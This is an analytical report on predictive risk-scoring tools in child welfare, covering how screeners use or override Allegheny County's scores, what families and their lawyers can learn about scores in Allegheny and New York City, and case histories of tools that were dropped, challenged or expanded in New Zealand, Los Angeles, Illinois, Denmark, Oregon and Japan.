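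Screeners also need to know what the score is for, because a worker who reads a 19 as a sign of immediate danger will misunderstand even a perfect forecast. Several screeners told Kawakami and colleagues that their job was to judge whether a child was safe now, so a two-year forecast of removal often seemed irrelevant. Hornby Zeller Associates had reported a similar confusion in the tool's first months, when a county staff member pointed out that screeners were used to "risk" meaning imminent danger.

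### Pressure to agree

Some Allegheny workers followed the score without believing it. County analysts held monthly meetings to review how often staff had overridden the mandatory label. The workers knew of no official limit on overrides, but several felt they had sometimes made too many. One supervisor described helping screeners decide whether they had to assign a high-risk case with no apparent safety concerns, since "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

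Workers also had to write down their reasons for overriding the label. The tool's designers wanted this step to make them stop and think, but the workers found it tedious. Some used the form to report scores that looked wrong and got replies explaining why the score was right. A few gave up, and workers thought they now disagreed with the score less often than before.

Supervisors also faced pressure to screen out referrals. Investigators complained about visits that seemed pointless, and supervisors found it hard to explain to people who never saw the score why a referral had been screened in. The researchers watched one supervisor screen out a referral with a score of 13, partly to spare investigators the work.

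Allegheny County DHS says supervisors overrode about a quarter of mandatory screen-ins in the early period, and the first Stanford evaluation implies a higher rate. Early on, screeners also rated each referral for risk and for the severity of the safety threat. Their decisions matched these ratings more closely than they matched the score, as would be expected, since the ratings were their own opinions.

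The county concludes that staff have used the tool in a "prudent manner". That conclusion fits the frequent overrides, but not the cases in which supervisors sent investigators to families against their own judgment. The county's review does mention that some screeners felt pressured.

Workers can follow a tool reluctantly even when they can see how it works. For *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), Saxena and Guha did two years of fieldwork at a private agency that provides services for Wisconsin's child welfare department, observing 80 team meetings and interviewing 20 staff. One of the agency's tools, CANS, uses a 104-item assessment of a child's needs and strengths to recommend a level of foster care and calculate payments to foster parents.

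Workers answer the questions themselves, so they know much more about the inputs than an Allegheny screener does. But 80 percent of those interviewed said they had to use the recommended level of care, even though they thought children did better with relatives. The tool also did not account for whether a suitable foster home was available. Saxena and Guha found that caseworkers had to do extra work to fix the problems such tools caused.

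Staff had a better opinion of 7ei, a simple tool for planning services around a child's trauma. The researchers say it led to better outcomes, but only after the agency had invested heavily in the training and support it needed. They base this on meetings and interviews rather than a comparison of outcomes. Neither tool scores hotline calls, so the study is better evidence about mandates than about predictive risk models.

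### When workers defer and when they disregard the score

The studies found both undue deference and disregard, under different working conditions:

| Setting | Rule | What workers tended to do |
|---|---|---|
| Allegheny, high-risk label | Investigate unless a supervisor overrides | Some complied against their judgment, while others overrode |
| Allegheny, middling scores | None | Disregarded the score |
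| Douglas County | None; the team discussed the case before seeing the score | Kept their original decision |
| Wisconsin, level of foster care | Use the recommended level | Complied, then dealt with the problems |

Workers tend to defer more to the scores where default rules or mandates apply. The most useful evidence is the contrast within Allegheny, where the same workers handled referrals with and without the high-risk label. But families with the label also have more alarming records, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules. The glitch studies weakly support the same conclusion.

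Workers also relied on the score when they were unsure, even when no rule required it. All four Allegheny supervisors and some of the screeners used it to help decide borderline cases, and one worker relied on it more when short of time. This may be sensible, since the county intended the score to add information. But a worker defers too much to the score if they treat a high number as a substitute for an allegation that would justify a visit.

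Teams in Douglas County discussed the scores together and tended to disregard them, as colleagues quickly gave one another reasons to doubt a surprising score. But those teams had also formed a view before they saw the score, which may have mattered more. Discussing a score doesn't always lead workers to dismiss it. Allegheny's screeners also discussed puzzling scores with nearby coworkers, and some still felt obliged to follow them. In the larger Colorado trial, the discussion notes suggest that seeing a score may have helped teams concentrate on what was new.

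In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), Lingwei Cheng and Alexandra Chouldechova found that less experienced hotline workers' decisions followed the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had made screening decisions before the tool existed. The senior workers also screened in more referrals, even after the researchers allowed for the score and other details of the case. Closer agreement with the score doesn't prove that a worker's judgment is better or worse, but as senior staff leave, an agency may lose the people most willing to question the score.

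These studies show less about training than about the other conditions. Douglas County required three hours of training, but some workers admitted that they hadn't read the materials or didn't know which records the model used. Allegheny County said in 2024 that it planned to offer a training module on the science behind its tool and to give screeners feedback on their overrides. Selective labels will make that feedback hard to get right. If the county treats the score as the correct answer for families it never investigated, it will teach screeners to agree with the model rather than notice its mistakes.

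## What families are told, and what they say about being scored

Families in Allegheny County can't see their score or its label. Call screeners can see one or the other, though they may not know why a score is high. In 2019, the county's Department of Human Services said that only screeners and their supervisors had access to scores, and that it was considering whether to change this. Three years later, the county still did not tell parents or their lawyers the scores, according to the Associated Press' *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*.

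### What an Allegheny family can find out

A family usually learns about a referral when an investigator comes to the door. The investigator can't see the score, so can't tell the family what it is. If the county screens the referral out, nobody visits, and the family may never learn that someone called the hotline or that software scored the children. Most scored families are probably screened out, since the county screened in only 41 percent of referrals under the first version of the tool. The county keeps the scores for quality checks and evaluation.

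Parents can't correct a mistake they don't know about. Suppose a father's file contains another man's jail record. A screener who finds the score surprising can report it, but the father can't, because nobody has shown him the score. Allegheny County's web page on the tool presents the methods, the evaluations and the ethics review, but no procedure for families to see a score, correct the records behind it or appeal. Parents can fight a removal in court with a lawyer's help, but the judge doesn't see the score either.

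The county restricts access to the scores partly to protect families. A high score can stigmatize them, and someone who sees it may look for evidence that confirms it. This is a good reason to keep scores from investigators and judges, but a weaker reason to keep them from parents. A parent who knew the score might mention it to the investigator, but the county could avoid that by releasing scores only after the investigation closes.

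Larimer County, Colorado, was testing a similar tool in 2022 and planned to share the scores if it went ahead. Thad Paul, a manager there, told the Associated Press that it was "unethical not to share the score with families". The plan would have made the county unusual. An ACLU lawyer later said the organization knew of no agency that told parents or their lawyers the score, according to ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*

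Robin Frank, a Pittsburgh lawyer, told the ABA Journal that a caseworker had said to two of her clients, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." By the county's account of its access rules, the caseworker could not have seen a score. The caseworker may have been guessing or talking about some other assessment, but the parents had no way to check.

### Published methods and missing reasons

Three problems can keep families from knowing about or understanding their scores, and each needs a different remedy. An agency may withhold the model's weights, or it may publish the model but not tell people when it has scored them. Even if it discloses both, a family may be unable to follow how more than a hundred variables produced one number.

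Allegheny publishes its variables and releases the weights on request. Richard Wexler, who runs the advocacy group NCCPR, complained to the ABA Journal that agencies list their data points without saying how much each one counts. That is only partly true of Allegheny. Even with the weights, though, a parent couldn't calculate the family's score without the values the software recorded for everyone on the referral.

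If the county did tell families their scores, it could also give reasons, because its model simply adds up weighted variables. One way is to compare the child with an average child in the county's data. The contribution of variable *j* to the difference between their totals is:

$$c_j = \beta_j\,(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$$

Here β is the variable's weight, *x* is its value for this child, and *x̄* is its average. With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

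| Variable | This child | Average child | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals in the past year | 3 | 1 | 0.4 | +0.8 |
| Parent ever in jail (1 = yes) | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| Earlier foster care (1 = yes) | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.2 |

The mother now has nothing specific to answer. If the county told this family that the score was high mainly because of three referrals in a year, she might explain that an ex-partner had made two of them during a custody dispute.

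Such a list would be as imperfect for parents as for screeners, and the county would also have to say which child produced the score. But a county could work on these problems. Allegheny families can't get reasons today mostly because of the policy on access, and only to a small degree because of the mathematics.

### New York's model for choosing cases to review

New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) uses its main risk model later in a case than Allegheny does, when it is already investigating the family. On the tenth day of the investigation, the model estimates how likely each child is to be the subject of a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse within the next 24 months. The highest estimate determines the result for the whole investigation.

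ACS conducts about 50,000 investigations a year, and its quality assurance unit can review about 3,000 of them, or 6 percent. The agency picks those with the highest risk estimates, according to the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026).

The agency built the model in-house after the deaths of two children, with help from academics at New York University and the City University of New York, Just Tech reports. It began using the model in May 2018. The fullest public account is The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025), which draws on an internal audit that the news outlet obtained through a public records request. The documents list 279 variables. The Markup and Defector give these examples:

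| Kind of variable | Examples |
|---|---|
| History with the agency | Past involvement, even where ACS found no abuse or neglect; earlier injuries to a child |
| Calls about the child | Their number and their length in minutes |
| Household | Mother's age; number and ages of siblings |
| Health | Caretaker's physical and mental health; a child's positive test for drugs or alcohol |
| Parent's own childhood | Whether the parent was abused |
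| Living conditions | State of the home; "financial resource management" |
| Place | Borough, community district and zoning area |

A mother can't change her age or what happened to her as a child, and she may not be able to afford to move to another district. The examples also don't show how much each variable matters, or whether a given value raises or lowers the estimate.

The list may be out of date, because ACS retrained the model in 2025 on investigations from 2012 to 2022, and the city has not said which variables the new version uses. Sources also differ on which years of cases ACS used to build the model. The Markup reports 2013 and 2014, while Just Tech gives 2009 to 2017 and counts more than 260 data points. The city's report, NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2025), gives April 2014 to April 2016.

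ACS also changed how it tested the model. It had tested the earlier version on cases from the year after the training period, which is close to how an agency uses a forecast. It tested the new version on a fifth of the cases from the same years as the training data. For two of the agency's other models, the city states that no family appears in both the training and the test data, but it does not say so for this one. If some families appear in both, the test will overstate the model's accuracy, as the first Allegheny test did. The city's reports contain no accuracy figures for either version.

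### What a high score sets off

ACS doesn't show the scores to its reviewers or investigators. But the reviewers know that the model selects cases with high estimates, so they can infer that a selected case ranks near the top.

The city says reviewers look for gaps in required paperwork and practice, then make sure the field office fixes them. Families are more likely to feel the effects of an "action meeting," which The Markup says a senior specialist may hold with investigators to direct them to take steps they might otherwise have skipped. ACS spokesperson Marisa Kaufman said these could include interviews with relatives and other people who know the family, referrals to services, and consultations with the agency's family court lawyers or clinical experts. A parent might notice only the extra steps, such as calls to the child's teacher.

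Because severe harm is rare, the model's predictions about hundreds of cases "are more likely to be incorrect than correct", as the agency's auditors acknowledge. If that is still true of the retrained model, more than 1,500 of the 3,000 families reviewed each year will have no substantiated abuse in the following two years. Some of those reviews may still help a child, for instance if the reviewer notices that an overworked investigator forgot an interview.

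ACS defends the model by pointing to its limited role. Kaufman said that staff make every decision about a family and that only a small fraction of cases end in removal. The agency can't review every investigation, so it needs some way to choose. Its auditors found that the model identified past cases that ended in harm more accurately than the agency's earlier criteria, such as a child under one or a caretaker who abused drugs or alcohol. This is a strong argument if the only question is which 3,000 cases to review.

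It is weaker as an argument that the model needs little outside scrutiny, a view that Defector attributes to the agency. Extra attention can lead to more interviews and more evidence, and nobody knows how often it leads to a removal. Kaufman said ACS had not studied how the reviews affect cases because it wasn't feasible to design such an experiment. That is hard to accept, since two Colorado counties managed to randomize access to scores. ACS could also compare families just above the cut-off with those just below it, without denying anyone a review. Removals are uncommon, so the comparison might need several years of cases, but the model has been in use since 2018. The comparison would reveal little about families at the very top of the list.

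The agency's auditors also found "substantial variation across race/ethnic groups", according to Defector. They attributed it partly to real differences and partly to bias in the data, and they acknowledged geography may be a partial proxy for race. Kaufman said ACS checks whether the model performs similarly for each group, but the city's yearly reports don't include the results.

### What the city discloses

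A city law requires agencies to report every year on the algorithmic tools they use. The report published in March 2026 covers 86 tools, including six from ACS, across 19 agencies. Each entry gives the tool's purpose, when the agency first used it, what data went into it and what it produces. Critics call the list imperfect, according to Route Fifty's *How NYC government is using AI* (2026).

The city's entry on the severe-harm model describes the inputs as the agency's own administrative data on "prior and current child welfare involvement", including investigations and time in foster care. That description may be correct, since those files could include a caretaker's mental health and a family's neighborhood. But few readers would guess from it that the model had used either, which is what a parent would most want to know.

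A family also can't use the report to find out about its own case. The Markup found that ACS doesn't tell families, their lawyers or its own caseworkers when the model flags an investigation. Nila Natarajan of Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents parents in family court, said the files her office receives from the agency contain no sign that such tools are used. Several lawyers and advocates first heard of the model from The Markup's reporters. ACS responded to an earlier request for the algorithm itself by citing an exemption for records whose release could endanger someone's life or safety.

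This is how the two places compare for a parent who wants to know more:

| | Allegheny County | New York City |
|---|---|---|
| Can the parent or a lawyer see the score? | No | No |
| Do investigators see it? | No, by county policy | No |
| Does it appear in court? | The courts have no access | Parents' lawyers find no trace of it |
| Is there a published way to correct or appeal it? | Apparently not | Apparently not |
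| What can the public read? | Variables, methods and evaluations; weights on request | A short yearly description |

Secrecy about individual cases also affects families who want help. One ACS model estimates which families in its prevention services, which aim to keep children at home, will apply to a homeless shelter. The agency uses it as one of several ways to choose candidates for 100 housing vouchers. A family that the model ranks too low could miss an offer without knowing that a ranking existed.

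Another model, which ACS introduced in February 2025, scores children about 100 days after their families begin prevention services. Senior staff use the scores to help decide which families should have an agency specialist at their next planning conference. The city lists "Supporting Family Voice in Decision-Making" among the purposes of the conference, but it doesn't say whether anyone tells the parents about the score.

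The New York Civil Liberties Union supports the Digital Fairness Act, a state bill that would require agencies to commission a civil rights audit before using an automated tool, inform the people they use it on, and let them contest the decision. In New York, a parent might struggle to identify a decision to contest, since ACS maintains that the model makes no decision about the family. A right to be notified and to correct the records would be easier to apply.

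### What parents say

The parents The Markup interviewed mostly objected to the use of their past. Karlena Hamblin grew up in foster care. After her first child was born, she developed symptoms of postpartum depression and checked herself into a psychiatric ward. She later lost her son to foster care. ACS began discussing her second child when she was three months pregnant. She will probably never find out whether the model flagged her, but she thinks a childhood in the system "could be used against you when you're older".

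ACS investigated Jasmine Mitchell twice and found the allegations baseless both times. She blames an ex-boyfriend for one investigation and a business partner for the other. "I'm still in the database," she said. Joyce McMillan, who runs a group that campaigns against the agency's practices, asked whether her neighborhood alone made her more likely to be abusive or neglectful.

None of them knew whether they had a high score, so they were commenting on the idea of being scored and on investigations they had already been through. Reporters also tend to find people with a grievance. Still, Mitchell identified a real weakness in the model, because a malicious call adds to the count of calls even if investigators find nothing.

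Shruti Pandey, who directs predictive analytics at ACS, calls the models a way to "flag high-risk cases for support". Some parents don't experience that support as help. Kiara Harris told Defector that she accepted prevention services because she feared losing her daughter if she refused and hoped to get diapers and other necessities. Instead, workers made frequent unannounced visits to her home and to her daughter's school and doctor. Her account doesn't involve a score, but it suggests why a parent might not welcome a tool that selects families for more attention.

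Ashleigh Washington, a social worker and doctoral candidate at the City University of New York, is studying one of the ACS models and its role in the regulation of Black families. *Calculated Risks* (Washington, 2026) starts from the premise that such models draw on "racially stratified data" and operate in systems already shaped by surveillance. This premise is not a finding about what parents think.

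Before Allegheny launched its tool, its DHS held three meetings with outside organizations and funders, then three open meetings to which it invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the ACLU. In December 2016, four months after the launch, Hornby Zeller Associates interviewed service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and family court representatives. These interviewees, who knew the system well but were not being scored themselves, were positive about the tool and wanted the county to keep them informed.

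### Workshops with families and workers

No one appears to have surveyed a representative sample of investigated parents about risk scores. The best evidence comes from small studies with volunteers, which can show what people worry about and why, but not what share of parents would accept a score.

The largest study is *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services*, which Anna Brown and colleagues published in 2019. They held workshops with 83 people, including families involved with child protection, agency employees and service providers. Participants were generally uncomfortable with algorithmic decisions, and much of their discomfort came from distrust of the existing system. A parent who believes caseworkers treat families unfairly has little reason to trust a model trained on caseworkers' records.

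Brown and colleagues concluded that agencies could make people more comfortable by being more transparent and communicating better. That seems plausible, but an agency could make people more comfortable with better leaflets without changing the score or treating them more fairly. Two of the study's co-authors, Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, built the Allegheny tool. The study focused mainly on how to make such tools more acceptable, so it offers less evidence on whether participants wanted them at all.

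In the 2021 study *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues gave parents and social workers an interface for exploring a model's data and predictions, and interviewed them as they used it. Participants could explain their views of fairness in detail once they had cases and errors in front of them. This matters because the statistical definitions of fairness conflict, so somebody has to choose between them. At present, developers and officials usually choose without asking the families.

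Logan Stapleton and colleagues asked whether agencies should use these models at all. For *Imagining New Futures Beyond Predictive Systems in Child Welfare* (2022), they held seven design workshops with 35 people who had been affected by the child welfare system or worked in it. Participants worried that the models would preserve or worsen existing problems. Some of their proposals used data in tools meant to support affected communities, while others involved little or no technology.

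Researchers asked different questions in the two sets of workshops, so the findings conflict less than they seem to. People asked how to improve a risk score suggest safeguards, while many answers about what families need have nothing to do with scoring.

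## Case histories: tools dropped, challenged or expanded

Several officials have decided against keeping an agency's risk score, some after seeing test results and others because of an ethical objection or after a public outcry. A few of the best-known failed tools never influenced a decision about a real family.

### New Zealand's study of newborns

In its 2012 White Paper for Vulnerable Children, New Zealand's government planned to use predictive modeling if a feasibility study and trials supported it, according to the Ministry of Social Development's *Final report on feasibility of using predictive risk modelling*. The ministry had commissioned the model from Rhema Vaithianathan's team. The ministry's *Vulnerable Children Predictive Modelling* reports that the developers described the model's accuracy as "fair, approaching good".

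In November 2014, officials proposed to test the model on every child born in 2015, about 60,000 babies. Software would score each baby from maternity, benefit and child protection records and link new data on the family every week or two. After two years, researchers would check how many high-scoring children had come to the authorities' attention. The model was meant to identify children at risk of physical, sexual or emotional abuse before the age of two, according to RNZ's *Child abuse risk study 'ethically flawed'* (2015).

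Anne Tolley, the new social development minister, stopped the study. She wrote "Not on my watch! These are children, not lab rats" on the briefing papers, and the ministry withdrew its application to an ethics committee. McLean reported in *Call to stop child abuse risk modelling study* that the ministry had asked the committee to hear the application in secret, and that the public learned about the plan only in July 2015. In Newstalk ZB's *Tolley puts a stop to child abuse study*, Tolley said she thought passionate officials had "got carried away".

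Tolley objected that researchers would watch children at high risk without helping them. The ministry replied that police and child protection staff would have answered reports as usual. *Governing by the Algorithm*, a teaching case by Bukowitz and O'Loughlin (2022), also says the ministry did not intend the study as she understood it. Tolley's objection and the ministry's reply are compatible. Staff would have responded if a neighbor had called about a high-scoring baby, but without a call the score could have sat unused in the database, a possibility that officials mentioned in their briefing.

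There is a scientific reason to leave scores unused. If an agency helps high-scoring families and no harm comes to their children, nobody can tell whether the help worked or the forecast was wrong. But Vaithianathan told RNZ that she didn't see what the study would add to tests on past records. She wanted to put the tool into use and closely examine its effects. The Colorado trials later did roughly that. They also hid some families' scores, but those families had already been reported, and a team discussed each referral.

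The ministry had asked two academics to give the ethics committee opposing views. Nevil Pierse, a public health statistician at the University of Otago, argued that slightly better predictions have little value when poverty and its effects cause so much of the abuse. He added that most children, even in the top 1 percent of risk, would probably not suffer abuse. Aron Shlonsky of the University of Melbourne found the plan "very compelling" and thought a model could make risk assessment less dependent on one person's bias, but he said the effort would be wasted unless effective services followed.

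The ministry replaced the study with a much smaller test on 20 anonymized past cases, costing up to NZ$100,000. Some social workers would see the model's score and others would not, and an expert panel would judge both groups' decisions. Twenty cases can show whether the score affects workers' decisions, but they are too few to measure how well it predicts abuse.

Some New Zealanders still regret the minister's decision. The economist Crampton (2023) blames centralized government, in which one minister can block an idea for years, and contrasts it with an American county that could try the model on its own. Tim Dare, who reviewed the ethics of both the New Zealand and Allegheny models, called the "lab rats" remark inflammatory.

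### Los Angeles and AURA

Los Angeles County worked with the software company SAS on AURA (Approach to Understanding Risk Assessment), which scored children in contact with the county's child welfare agency on the likelihood of a "tragic outcome". The pilot ended in October 2014. The county reported the results in May 2017 in *Examination of Using Structured Decision Making and Predictive Analytics in Assessing Safety* by Michael Nash, a retired judge who ran the county's Office of Child Protection.

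In a test, AURA correctly identified 171 children at the highest risk and wrongly flagged 3,829, so 4.3 percent of its flags were correct. According to the ACLU of Washington, which opposes such tools, the 171 were 76 percent of the cases that ended in death or severe injury. That implies AURA missed roughly 54 of about 225 such cases.

The model therefore flagged most of the children who later died or were severely injured. Most of its flags were wrong because these outcomes are so rare. Nash described the wrongly flagged children as not at risk, but the test could show only that they did not die or suffer severe injury.

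One correct flag in 23 might be acceptable if a flag only made a supervisor reread the file, but it would be a terrible basis for taking children from their parents. Nash worried that the agency could not respond effectively to so many false alarms. He also objected that SAS kept the model's workings secret, so nobody at the county could see how the variables affected a score. The county's child welfare department dropped AURA. According to a column in WitnessLA, SAS had tested it only on past reports, so no family had faced extra scrutiny because of it.

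The county had asked for the report after the death of an 11-year-old boy, Yonatan A., in August 2016. His family had been investigated four times. The county's existing Structured Decision Making checklist had rated the family high-risk each time, but the agency did not act on the warning.

Nash's report, which covers children who later died, nearly died or had another critical incident, suggests that this was common. When the checklist had shown a high or very high risk but staff had not substantiated the allegation, the agency had opened a case for 5 of 167 children. When staff had substantiated the allegation, it had opened a case for 304 of 471. Because the analysis left out families whose children came to no harm, it can't show how often the checklist was wrong. It does show that a more accurate forecast would have done little for these children while staff decided mainly by whether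 they could prove the latest allegation.

Nash recommended keeping the checklist and retraining staff to use it. He wanted the county to decide in advance what any later predictive model would predict and who would see the result. He also wanted a transparent design and independent evaluations.

### Illinois and Rapid Safety Feedback

Rapid Safety Feedback began in Hillsborough County, Florida. Eckerd, a nonprofit that provided child welfare services there, studied a recent spike in child deaths to find ways of preventing more, according to The Chronicle of Social Change's *Los Angeles Eyes Florida's Child Fatality Prevention System*. In testimony to Congress for Eckerd, Lindert (2016) credited the organization with ending a pattern of child homicides and said that five states had become partners. The end of that pattern is weak evidence that Eckerd's work prevented deaths, because child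 homicides are so rare in one county that a spike will usually be followed by a quieter period even without intervention.

In Illinois, Eckerd and its for-profit partner, Mindshare Technology, gave a score from 1 to 100 to children named in hotline allegations of abuse. The state's Department of Children and Family Services (DCFS) told the public that the score rated a child's risk of being killed or severely injured within two years (Jackson and Marx, 2017, *Data mining program designed to predict child abuse proves unreliable, DCFS says*, Chicago Tribune).

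The Tribune found that the software had given about 4,100 children a 90 percent chance of death or serious injury, and 369 a 100 percent chance, according to Gizmodo's *Illinois Scraps Child Abuse Prediction Software*. The software did not flag Itachi Boyle or Semaj Crosby, two children under two who died after multiple allegations. In December 2017, the DCFS director, Beverly Walker, ended the program because it "didn't seem to be predicting much".

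If the scores had been probabilities, nearly 3,700 of the 4,100 children would have died or suffered a serious injury within two years. Eckerd Connects, as the nonprofit was by then called, replied that they were never probabilities. A score measured how closely a child's case matched past cases that had ended badly. Eckerd admitted that the wording on the state's website was confusing and said it had corrected it. An Illinois worker who saw a score of 100 could easily have taken it to mean that harm was certain, just as an Allegheny screener could mistake a rank for a percentage.

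Eckerd also argued that 4,100 was less than 3 percent of the at least 150,000 cases it had analyzed. That fairly answers the complaint about volume, since New York City's reviewers look at about 6 percent of investigations. The two missed deaths don't show whether the tool works, because even a good tool that flags so few children will miss some deaths. Judging it fairly would require the number of deaths and severe injuries among the children it flagged, which Los Angeles published for AURA. Walker's opinion is the best available evidence on Illinois, but it doesn't replace a test of the tool.

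Eckerd said that DCFS had acknowledged multiple errors in the data it supplied and that better data would have produced different results, but even if that is true, an agency has to use the records it has.

The contract raised a separate concern because Walker's predecessor, George Sheldon, had worked closely with Eckerd in Florida and had made the program central to his promised reforms. Miller (2017), in *DCFS says it's scrapping predictive analytics program*, quotes an earlier Tribune story that put the contract at $375,000, compared with $366,000 in later reports. Sheldon's connection to Eckerd is a reason to want an outside test before the state pays, though it doesn't show that the model was bad.

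After the program ended, DCFS planned to change how it indexed and linked its investigations. The Associated Press (2017) reported that it was also considering a change in the law that would let it keep records of past unproven allegations. DCFS could therefore have kept more records on some families even after it stopped scoring them.

### A statewide test of the same product

In *Rapid Safety Feedback*, a risk-scoring model picks out investigations, and reviewers check the quality of the work while each investigation is still open and coach staff where necessary. *Examining the effects of the Eckerd rapid safety feedback process* (2022), a peer-reviewed study of an unnamed state, tested the whole process. The researchers compared high-risk children whose investigations received the extra review with others who received the usual service, looking for severe physical abuse, sexual abuse or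 neglect in the following 12 months.

The extra review did not reduce severe maltreatment. The odds ratio was 1.05, where 1 means no difference and a lower number means less harm. If 10 in 100 high-risk children would suffer severe maltreatment without the review, about 10.4 in 100 would with it. The researchers suggest that harm up to a year later may be too remote from a process meant to produce a good investigation and safety plan.

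The study was not randomized, so the children who received the review may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not measure. It also does not show whether the model ranked children well, because a good forecast combined with useless coaching would give the same result. Still, it is much better evidence than the Florida death counts. New York City's agency also uses a model to select investigations for review, but it has published no comparable study.

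### The Gladsaxe points system

The Danish plan known as the Gladsaxe model, after a suburb of Copenhagen, was meant to find vulnerable children before they showed any sign of needing help. Gladsaxe and two other municipalities, Guldborgsund and Ikast-Brande, asked for an exemption from data protection rules so they could combine records on families. The system covered all families with children, not just those someone had reported.

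Alfter (2019), in *Automating Society 2019*, lists some of the points:

| Risk indicator | Points |
|---|---|
| Mental illness | 3,000 |
| Missed doctor's appointment | 1,000 |
| Unemployment | 500 |
| Missed dentist's appointment | 300 |

Divorce also counted toward the score. If the points are simply added, an unemployed parent who missed one appointment of each kind would have 1,800, while a parent with a mental illness who kept every appointment would have 3,000.

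The newspaper Politiken described the plan in early 2018, and the public reacted strongly. Danes joked that single parents who forgot a dentist appointment should watch out. The government still planned to extend the model to the whole country as part of its "ghetto plan", which also included harsher punishments for crimes in certain neighborhoods and compulsory day care. In September 2018, a minister was still discussing legislation. By December, a spokesperson for one of the governing parties had told Politiken that the proposal was shelved.

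Alfter does not report how well the points predicted anything, and accuracy seems to have played little part in the argument. People objected to the government combining private records about families who had done nothing to attract its attention. The points also made the plan much easier for newspaper readers to understand and ridicule than a list of 126 regression weights would have.

### Oregon and Japan

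Oregon's Department of Human Services based its Safety at Screening Tool on Allegheny's, so it presumably also predicted later contact with the agency rather than harm itself. The state ended it in June 2022, according to Project Milk Carton (2026), a newsletter critical of these tools. Weeks earlier, the Associated Press had published an investigation of racial disparities in the Allegheny tool.

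That investigation drew on the study by Cheng and colleagues, according to a summary by the NCJA, a criminal justice association. Erin Dalton, by then the director of Allegheny's Department of Human Services, defended the tool, saying that nobody should have to make about 15,000 of these decisions a year with such imperfect information.

The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the news coverage influenced Oregon. The Associated Press investigation also doesn't show that Oregon's own tool had the same racial gap, since the two states have different records and families.

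Oregon went back to Structured Decision Making, a checklist. Project Milk Carton considers this more open because a person can read the questions and challenge the answers. But in Los Angeles, Nash called the same system a "black box" because its owner did not reveal how it had weighted the factors. A parent can probably challenge a checklist more easily than a regression on linked records, but only if the agency shows the parent the completed form.

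Japan reportedly shelved a national test of an AI tool in 2025 because of its error rate. An error rate is hard to interpret alone, because software that misses children in danger can have the same rate as software that flags safe ones. An agency that already screens well also needs a better tool than an agency that screens poorly.

### The Justice Department and the Allegheny tool

The most serious known legal challenge to a tool still in use concerns disability. In January 2023, the Associated Press reported that civil rights lawyers at the US Justice Department were scrutinizing the Allegheny tool, after complaints filed in 2022 alleged that it discriminated against people with disabilities. The ACLU's audit later showed that a record of behavioral health treatment could raise a score by up to three points.

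The department does not appear to have announced any outcome. Project Milk Carton looked in 2026 for findings, a settlement or an enforcement action and found none. An earlier installment, *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), called the matter an open federal inquiry, which may be too strong because the department could have closed it without telling the public.

The silence doesn't show whether Allegheny County broke the law, because lawyers can examine a complaint for years and then find no violation. The county has kept using the tool, although it has more than once changed which behavioral health records the model uses.

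### A second model in Los Angeles

After AURA, Los Angeles County continued to pursue prediction by joining a California research project led by the Children's Data Network, along with Monterey and San Francisco counties and Vaithianathan's center in Auckland, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *California Child Welfare Predictive Risk Model Proof of Concept*. Nash had described the project as a "glass box", in contrast to AURA.

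Los Angeles County later built a separate Risk Stratification Model to help supervisors manage open investigations. The county DCFS's *Risk Stratification Methodology Report* (2022) explains the methods, which makes the model more transparent than AURA was. The county tried the model in three offices. According to Project Milk Carton, by late 2024 the county had reported improvements in child safety and announced that it would adopt the model permanently and expand it.

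The newsletter gives no figures for those improvements, so they are hard to judge. Three offices could do better than the rest because of a good manager, lighter caseloads or chance. A convincing evaluation would compare the three offices with similar ones that had no scores, before and after the pilot began, and would count harms that investigators don't record themselves. The county's second attempt shows that its officials were still willing to use predictive models after one had failed.

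AURA sorted children by the chance of a catastrophe, and the county feared that false alarms would overwhelm the system. The newer model directs supervisors' attention within investigations the agency has to complete anyway, so a wrong flag probably takes less staff time. The burden on the family depends on what the supervisor then asks the investigator to do.

### Federal money for state pilots

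The Administration for Children and Families, part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, offered up to ten awards of $400,000 to $600,000 each, about $6 million in all. Applications closed on July 13, 2026. According to PMC Intelligence Desk, the agency sought tools to support decisions during hotline intake, flag high-risk cases during investigations, and find and keep foster and adoptive families.

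The ten recipients are eight states, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. Only state, territorial and tribal agencies could apply, which excluded counties such as Allegheny and Los Angeles, where most American experience with risk scoring has been gained. The agency plans two more rounds of applications, in June 2027 and June 2028.

The awards are small for building and running a statewide model. Each comes to about $200,000 a year over a three-year pilot, while Allegheny County spent about $1.2 million on its first version and two evaluations. A state could save money by adapting an existing model or skipping an outside evaluation. Skipping the evaluation would be a poor way to save, since a state could learn much more at little extra cost by withholding scores from a random group of cases.

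### Why the tools ended

| Tool | Used on live cases? | Who ended it | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand's newborn study | No | Minister | Watching children without helping them |
| AURA, Los Angeles | No | County agency | Too many false positives; secret design |
| Rapid Safety Feedback, Illinois | Yes | Agency director | Poor prediction |
| Gladsaxe, Denmark | Unclear | National government | Not clear, but public opposition was strong |
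| Safety at Screening Tool, Oregon | Yes | State agency | Not clear; followed critical news coverage |
| Japan's national test | Apparently not | National government | Error rate, reportedly |

Poor prediction is the most common reason for dropping a tool, but officials judged it by different standards. Los Angeles counted both correct and false alarms. Illinois relied heavily on deaths the software had missed. In the English pilots, researchers set a threshold before they saw any results, which made it harder for anyone to change the standard afterward.

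Secrecy alone has not been enough to end a tool. New York City has used its model since 2018, although it does not tell families or their lawyers when the model flags them. Secrecy made AURA harder to defend, because the county couldn't examine the model to see whether it could be fixed. In Denmark, openness did more damage to the tool, because people could see how many points the government assigned to divorce or a missed appointment.

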